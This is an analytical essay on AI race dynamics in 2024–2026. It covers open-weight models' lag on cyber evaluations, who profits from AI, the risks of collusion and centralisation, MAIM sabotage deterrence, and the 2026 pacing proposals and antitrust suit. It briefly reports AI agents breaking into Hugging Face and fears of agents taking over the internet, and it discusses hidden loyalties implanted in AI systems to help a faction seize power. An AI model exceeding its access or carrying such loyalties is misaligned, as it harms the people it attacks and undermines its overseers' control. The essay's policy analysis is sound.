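An average over many benchmarks can hide a longer lead in a skill directly relevant to power. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

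The estimate combines two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others requiring more than ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model might also stall because it cannot follow a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. The networks had no active defenders, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

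The apparent narrowing may also have been temporary. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat them. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still well behind the strongest closed American models. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. In October Epoch AI put the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

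Z.ai's own test results were much more flattering. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Taken alone, that score would suggest there was no lag, but the independent measurements deserve more weight because they cover more skills and come from organisations that are not selling the model.

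### Leads that public scores do not capture

Public scores may understate a lead because they leave out unreleased models. Suppose one laboratory tests each model for four months before release, and its rival releases immediately. If they release equal models on the same day, their public scores will be tied, although the first laboratory is four months ahead. It can use the model in its own research during those months, which is one way a small lead might grow. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

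Companies with equal benchmark scores may not be equally powerful, because one may have more chips, customers, government contracts or political allies. A short lead on benchmarks is therefore good evidence that a developer can't keep a capability to itself for long, but weaker evidence that it can't dominate its rivals in some other way.

### DeepSeek R1 and the speed of copying

The best-known test of how fast rivals can copy a lead began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that reasoning models far outperformed the best Claude models of the time. DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview.

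OpenAI had not published how o1 worked, but secrecy protected its advance for only a few months. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 405B, had taken more than a year to arrive. In January 2025 Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI could hardly have charged a monopolist's price for long when anyone could download a similar system.

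But R1 was an incomplete copy and, according to the WeirdML analysis, did not fully catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further, claiming that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. This opinion is surely an exaggeration, but it points to a gap between doing well in tests and being useful. They think the situation had changed by August 2026, when GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

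The leaders also kept improving their models. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an improved R1 that scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored three months earlier. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.3.

R1 suggests that openness makes less difference to how close a race is than Bostrom expected, because a capable rival can reproduce much of a secret method once it knows the method works. If DeepSeek had kept R1's parameters private, OpenAI would still have had a new competitor, but other companies and researchers could not have run or adapted the model themselves.

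### What users gained

Competition benefits users if they pay less for the same capability. AISI compared the costs of two open-weight models with those of the older closed models that performed about as well on the short cyber tasks. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that may be a word or part of one. The table gives the price of a run of 100 million tokens and the average cost per task, counting only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

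| Closed model and open-weight follower | Cost of 100 million tokens | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, then GLM-5.2 | $85, then $46 | $15.17, then $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, then DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85, then $1.19 | $12.50, then $0.28 |

The price gap between two models depends on whether it is measured per token or per completed task, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. DeepSeek V4-Pro is 71 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 per token but 45 times cheaper per task. GLM-5.2 is 1.8 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 per token and 2.5 times cheaper per task. The comparison is rough because the token prices come from runs on the simulated networks and the task prices from the short tasks. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open-weight models on other companies' computers.

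The cost per completed task is closer to what a customer cares about, but these figures leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds once in ten attempts. Each success costs $10 on average, and somebody has to check the nine failures. A model that costs $6 per attempt and always succeeds would be cheaper. So prices may have fallen much less for difficult work than for routine work.

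Economists measure a buyer's gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would have paid and the price. For example, a firm that would pay up to $20 for one of these tasks has a surplus of $4.83 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $15.17 and $13.88 at GLM-5.2's price of $6.12. Users can therefore gain more while AI companies earn less, so revenue alone does not measure users' gains.

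Cheaper models also let people use AI without depending on a large company. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. A user with such a card can keep running the model whatever its developer later decides.

The best figures on use by firms come from Anthropic's filing for its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, as did over 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list. Large American companies seem to be heavier users than large companies elsewhere, though the worldwide list also includes American firms and many smaller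 ones. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't cover people in poor countries or firms that use free models.

The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. This growth suggests that firms see value in what they are buying, although many may have been experimenting or trying not to fall behind competitors.

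A firm's gains from using AI reach people other than its shareholders only if the firm passes them on. A bank that uses AI to process loans more cheaply might charge borrowers less or pay its staff more, but it might also keep the savings as profit for its shareholders.

### What owners gained

Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October 2026, giving outsiders their first full view of the company's finances. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* with later ones from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

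| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion |

American rules require companies to include audited annual accounts in such a filing. The figures for parts of 2026 are Anthropic's own, and auditors do not normally give a full opinion on part-year results. Before the filing, outsiders had to rely on estimates of annual recurring revenue, which project recent sales over a full year. In August, Cloutier and colleagues estimated more than $65 billion, which was about right, since four times the third-quarter revenue is $68 billion.

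Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue. According to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of this was not money the company had spent. Investors held notes and other agreements that they could exchange for shares, and these became more valuable as Anthropic did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company, so most of the reported loss was a gain for some of its investors.

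Anthropic's share sale in November made its owners' gains clearer. The company priced its shares at $83, which The Tech Portal calculates valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.5 trillion if everyone entitled to more shares took them. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. WGCU reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, which would have brought them about $1.9 billion.

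Bostrom's plan for open global investment relies on people around the world being able to buy shares in AI companies. From 19 November, anyone with a suitable brokerage account could buy shares in Anthropic, but much of the growth had already gone to earlier investors. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so people who had received them at the offer price had gained 17%, while people who bought at the opening price had lost 13%. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic also plans to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. At the offer price, that would be worth $55 billion to $75 billion, which is large for a charity but small compared with what private owners hold.

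### The suppliers of chips and data centres

Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to other companies. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. The Tech Portal reports that it has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for the same purpose. At the third quarter's rate, that is thirteen years of revenue, and the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than one year's revenue.

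Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI, makes far larger profits than the developers whose accounts are public. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its reported net income was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That profit was 56% of revenue, while Anthropic made a small operating loss in nearly the same months.

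Anthropic might have been profitable if it had expanded more slowly, so its loss does not prove that competition had held down its prices. But the contrast shows that a close race between developers can enrich a company outside the race. When OpenAI and Anthropic are evenly matched, each has reason to buy more chips than the other. Nvidia gains from those purchases whichever developer wins, and it can charge more when they have fewer alternatives to its chips.

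The buyers of Nvidia's chips are also concentrated. Hyperscale customers, the few companies that run the largest data-centre networks, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre sales. Growth rates reported by Tom's Hardware put their share at about 69% a year earlier. Spending has become somewhat less concentrated, although the other buyers include firms that rent computing power to the same AI developers.

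Suppliers are becoming owners too. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale. Anthropic can spend the money on chips and computing power that some of these companies sell. If Anthropic succeeds, those suppliers profit from both their sales and their shares.

### Who may use the strongest systems

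Even when AI developers are close rivals, they can all restrict access to their best capabilities and so decide who benefits from them. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but reserved its most advanced cyber functions for a small group, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

Safety is a serious reason for such limits, because a model that can find a security flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Early access lets defenders repair their systems before criminals have an equally capable tool. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users and improve the model's safeguards. It loses most of these options once it publishes the parameters, because users can remove the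 safeguards from their copies and share the altered versions.

A later test showed why the head start matters. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which lets attackers find the flaw by studying the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

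Z.ai, whose business depends on sharing its models, had restricted GLM-5.3 too. In August it let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying releasing the parameters to finish its safety work. Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October, so the delay apparently lasted about two months.

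In a close race, people can soon find another source for a capability that only one company restricts. But if every company near the front restricts it, outsiders have to wait for a developer willing to release it, however small the leads are. On the cyber tasks of 2026, that wait was roughly four to seven months. An open-weight release then gives the capability to small firms, independent researchers and attackers at the same time.

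## 2024–2026: when the close rivals are themselves small groups

A close race makes it hard for any one AI company to shut out the others. It does much less to protect people outside the race, because the boards of a few companies and the leaders of the American and Chinese governments are still a very small group.

The danger to outsiders depends on how far ahead the leaders are as a group. Suppose the American laboratories are about two months apart and the best Chinese one is seven months behind them, roughly the average gap that Epoch AI measured. If a follower has a constant chance of catching up each month, a single American laboratory that needs six months to secure its position has a 5% chance of doing so before a rival catches up. If the American laboratories acted together, the chance would be 42%.

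The close rivals might act together because they merged or colluded, or because their government took them over. A faction might also use the rivals' AI systems to seize the government.

### Mergers and collusion

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one, partly because competition law discourages monopolies. Its rough condition for having more than one is that total revenue must be more than double the cost of building the system. If a system costs $100 billion and buyers spend $250 billion in total, two developers can split the revenue and cover their costs, but three would get about $83 billion each and lose money.

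Companies can also compete less while staying separate. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it gains when its rival does well. Bostrom suggested this kind of cross-ownership to make losing the race more tolerable, but it also gives the owner less reason to undercut its rival's prices.

A standard economic model shows when collusion lasts. Suppose n equal companies share a monopolist's profit. A company that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the value a company puts on a dollar of profit in the next period, compared with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement pays if:

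δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two companies can sustain collusion if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5, but ten companies need at least 0.9. Two evenly matched leaders are in a very close race, but they are also in the best position to form a cartel. The cartel is harder to sustain if they expect one of them to win outright soon, because future cooperation is then worth less.

Companies can collude on more than prices. In 1969 the American government accused the country's largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI companies could similarly agree to delay an expensive improvement or to keep their strongest systems from the public.

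### When a government takes over its laboratories

A government could combine four evenly matched companies into one project by law. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project of this kind, a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version of the proposal in which the government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a single site.

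These companies' short leads over one another would then no longer protect anyone, because all their systems would have the same owner. Only courts, voters, the project's own staff and foreign states could still check that owner.

### A faction that uses AI to seize a government

People who seize a government have always needed many helpers, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the ministries running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' work. They worried that AI systems might obey only the head of a company or state, that insiders might secretly make a system loyal to themselves before others come to rely on it, and that a few people might have exclusive access to very powerful capabilities.

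Under the proposed safeguards, developers would train their systems to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, and would let independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. Governments would require military AI to obey the law and would prevent any single official from controlling all of it. Several bodies, including different branches of government, would have access to the most powerful capabilities.

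Rival developers would help most by preventing any one group from having exclusive access to the most capable AI. If one company's managers tried to use their best system against the state, a legislature or court could turn to another company with an equally capable system. Forethought adds that rivals have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct, and that a company under competitive pressure has to sell its strongest systems instead of keeping them.

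But a president or general who already commands the army doesn't need more advanced AI than other laboratories to seize power. Three equally advanced companies might all sell to the same defence ministry. A hidden loyalty could also remain in an AI system long after competitors had caught up, and they could not examine the model if its developer kept the parameters private. If a takeover took only a week, even a rival with an equal system might have neither the time nor the legal authority to intervene.

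### One national project or several

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, is a well-known argument for a government-led American project with a firm lead over China. Like Bostrom, he valued a long lead because it leaves time for safety work. With a lead of two years instead of two months, he wrote, the United States and its allies could stop at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power from making AI stronger to making it safer. He thought a treaty was unlikely to hold because each side would gain so much by breaking it. He preferred the American approach to nuclear weapons, in which a dominant power enforced restrictions and offered other countries help with peaceful uses.

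He argued that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their algorithms or a finished model. China could then run its own programme with less caution. He also expected it to build data centres quickly, since in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

Aschenbrenner feared a dictator whose robotic army and police obeyed perfectly, which would make coups and popular revolts impossible. He trusted the checks on an elected American government more than those on a company's executives. This is the weakest part of his case, because an American leader with such an army would also escape many of those checks.

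Forethought's best guess was the opposite, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, although it called the matter very uncertain. A single project would have no Western competitor and would work more closely with the government, and the public would probably get less access to advanced AI. The government could require the project to sell its services and accept outside oversight, but Forethought pointed out that these requirements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a project that became very powerful could more easily abandon them.

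Forethought found it unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke attacks earlier. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. If centralisation did make theft harder, Forethought expected it to stop terrorists and small states more reliably than it would stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

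Centralisation would reduce racing between Western companies, but Forethought believed that regulation could achieve much of the same reduction. It also believed that companies compete to look responsible, for example by publishing safety research or finding faults in one another's systems. It acknowledged that its conclusion depended partly on putting the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%. People who put this risk much higher have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

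Much of the disagreement is about whether Beijing or Washington seems the more dangerous monopolist. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead was also much longer than the one the United States had by 2026, when Chinese models were on average seven months behind. Merging the American laboratories would not by itself have added the other seventeen months.

Forethought also describes arrangements that fall between a single project and several competing ones. A central project might only train and test the largest models, while private companies adapt and sell near-leading versions. Alternatively, the leader could be required to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. The buyers would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and about two years behind if it grew threefold. The rule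 would prevent a very long lead without making the race especially close.

### How centralising at home affects the race abroad

A single American project would end competition between American companies, but it could either intensify or ease the race with China. Pooling the country's chips might speed up American progress and create enough of a lead for the project to slow down later. But China might respond by centralising its own AI development, or by trying harder to sabotage the American project or steal from it.

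The numbers below are invented, except for the United States' initial seven-month lead. A speed of 1 means each country's current rate of progress.

| American speed | Chinese speed | American lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | 13 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 months |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 months |

If only the United States speeds up, its lead almost doubles. If both countries speed up equally, the lead shrinks by a third, because China makes the same progress in less time. In the last row, bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas cancel part of the American gain, and the lead falls to just over two months.

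A longer lead might also go unused. Forethought notes that politicians may find it hard to slow down at the dangerous stage if the government justifies the project as a way to beat China. The outcome depends heavily on how China would react, and the 2024 arguments about this offer more speculation than evidence.

### Sabotage as a check on dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state behind in the race can prevent another state's monopoly without catching up, by disabling the leader's project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

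The argument assumes that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens all other states, because the state may dominate them if it keeps control of its AI and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to intervene before the project is complete. They could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or degrade the model. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then consider missile strikes or wider hostilities.

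The leader would find it hard to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that superpowers already face this vulnerability and may postpone superintelligence because of it.

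The standoff is meant to be temporary. A state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which a rival has a reason to accept if it wants to train more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect rival data centres and report only whether the centres comply with agreed limits, without revealing secrets. They also mention a joint off-switch, which would resemble Bostrom's plan to let a group of countries shut down an AGI company.

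If the threat of sabotage works, it prevents any one state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, even one that is far ahead. But it directly protects only states capable of sabotage, and it doesn't affect how they divide the gains at home. The United States and China could deter each other while a few people in each country kept most of the benefits.

### Detection and escalation

A threat of sabotage deters a state only if the likely loss outweighs the possible gain. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth G to the state that makes it, a disabled project costs it C, and q is the chance that rivals detect and disable the project in time. The state has no reason to try if:

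q > G / (G + C)

| Cost of being disabled, compared with the gain from success | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times | 20% |

A cyberattack that wastes only money and a few months falls near the top of the table, so it would deter only if it were almost certain to succeed. A threat of war might deter at much lower odds, but it is far more dangerous. The calculation ignores the risk of losing control of the AI, which would make the bid less attractive to a government that took it seriously.

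A dangerous project may be difficult to detect. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not an improved algorithm or whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a dangerous system. If takeoff lasted only days, rivals might discover the project too late. They might also attack a harmless project by mistake. If three states each had a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that another's project threatened them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14% a year.

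Secret sabotage is a poor warning because its victim may never learn of the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. For the same reason, a government might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate.

They recommend that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres away from cities, and develop cyberattacks that make missile strikes unnecessary. These measures would limit accidents but would help less if a state believed it was about to lose permanently, since it would then have reason to use every means available.

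Historical evidence is also mixed on whether states will act as MAIM predicts. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States tolerated that bomb partly because its own arsenal was still far larger, but a state whose rival had the only superintelligence might have no such counterweight.

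### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

Developers might avoid both a reckless race and a monopoly if they all slowed down at once. Felstead (2026) reported in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in June 2026.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who signed it, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required coordination. Altman said developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do, although all would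 prefer that everyone slowed down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that outsiders could check whether it kept its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
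- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said he wanted to give safety work time to keep up, not to stop progress. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over much of the internet. He thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

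Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

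### A balance among leaders or a cartel

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company slows equally, the leading companies keep their lead, which makes the plan easier for them to accept and explains why critics suspected a cartel.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compared the use of the evaluators to a familiar tactic for raising rivals' costs, in which a company voluntarily accepts an expensive rule and then asks the state to impose it on competitors who can less easily afford it.

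The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that such burdens would crush new companies and might eventually hurt open-source developers too. It also questioned whether the evaluators would be independent, reporting that Anthropic had agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to do the evaluations.

Whether pacing protects the leaders depends largely on whether it also binds the companies behind them. Suppose the leaders voluntarily halve their speed while open-weight developers, who are four months behind, do not slow down. The followers would catch up in eight months, and the agreement would have spread power more widely. In practice they would probably take longer, because they learn partly from the leaders' models. If the law imposed the same limit on everyone, the gap would not close, and fixed costs such as evaluators' fees would burden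 small companies most.

A limit that exempts the companies behind the leaders may not make anyone safer, since those companies would soon reach the same dangerous capabilities. A rule could instead apply only above a high level of capability, so that smaller companies could reach that level without paying for evaluators. Strict limits on what the leaders may discuss would also help, because people who meet to agree on safety tests can use the same meetings to agree on prices or on which customers to refuse.

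### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements* that opponents could call a pacing agreement a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but the firm thought it covered pacing only in part. A shared laboratory for safety tests fits that law more easily than a promise not to build something.

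Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information about dangers. A good motive is not a general defence under that law. An association of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding as necessary for public safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

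Amodei had acknowledged that some conversations between companies would require a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs asked for an injunction and triple damages.

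The plaintiffs relied only on public statements and press reports, and did not claim that the safety concerns were false. A court would still have to decide whether broadly supporting the same goal amounts to an agreement. The case also bears on who benefits from AI, because pacing hurts customers if a better product arrives later. It helps them if the delay prevents a disaster, but that benefit is much harder to prove in court.

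Some critics of the companies opposed any exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one a ruse.

The companies would not need an exemption if a government imposed the limits itself. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the research centre GovAI, describes four arrangements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or hire a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all of them. Under the fourth, the law would require each developer to test its models and stop if it found dangerous capabilities. This avoids an agreement between competitors, but Il Foglio's objection fits it best because it binds every company. The limits could still protect the leaders even though they are lawful.

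### From company promises to governments

In late September, Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord's support for measures similar to embedded evaluators and proposed principles for binding legislation. The law would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI development, especially to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this plan voluntarily and had often given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission.

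Governments had been less enthusiastic about slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei's support for restricting chip exports to China made that accusation somewhat more plausible, because under his plan China would cooperate on safety while the United States tried to keep it behind.

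The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote, and to hold a dialogue on AI. The hotline might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding of the kind MAIM makes possible, since a government could ask whether a failure was an accident before it retaliated. Neither measure limits how fast either country develops AI. A limit would require each country to check what the other was training, and Hendrycks and colleagues described the AI inspectors they suggested for this as still speculative.
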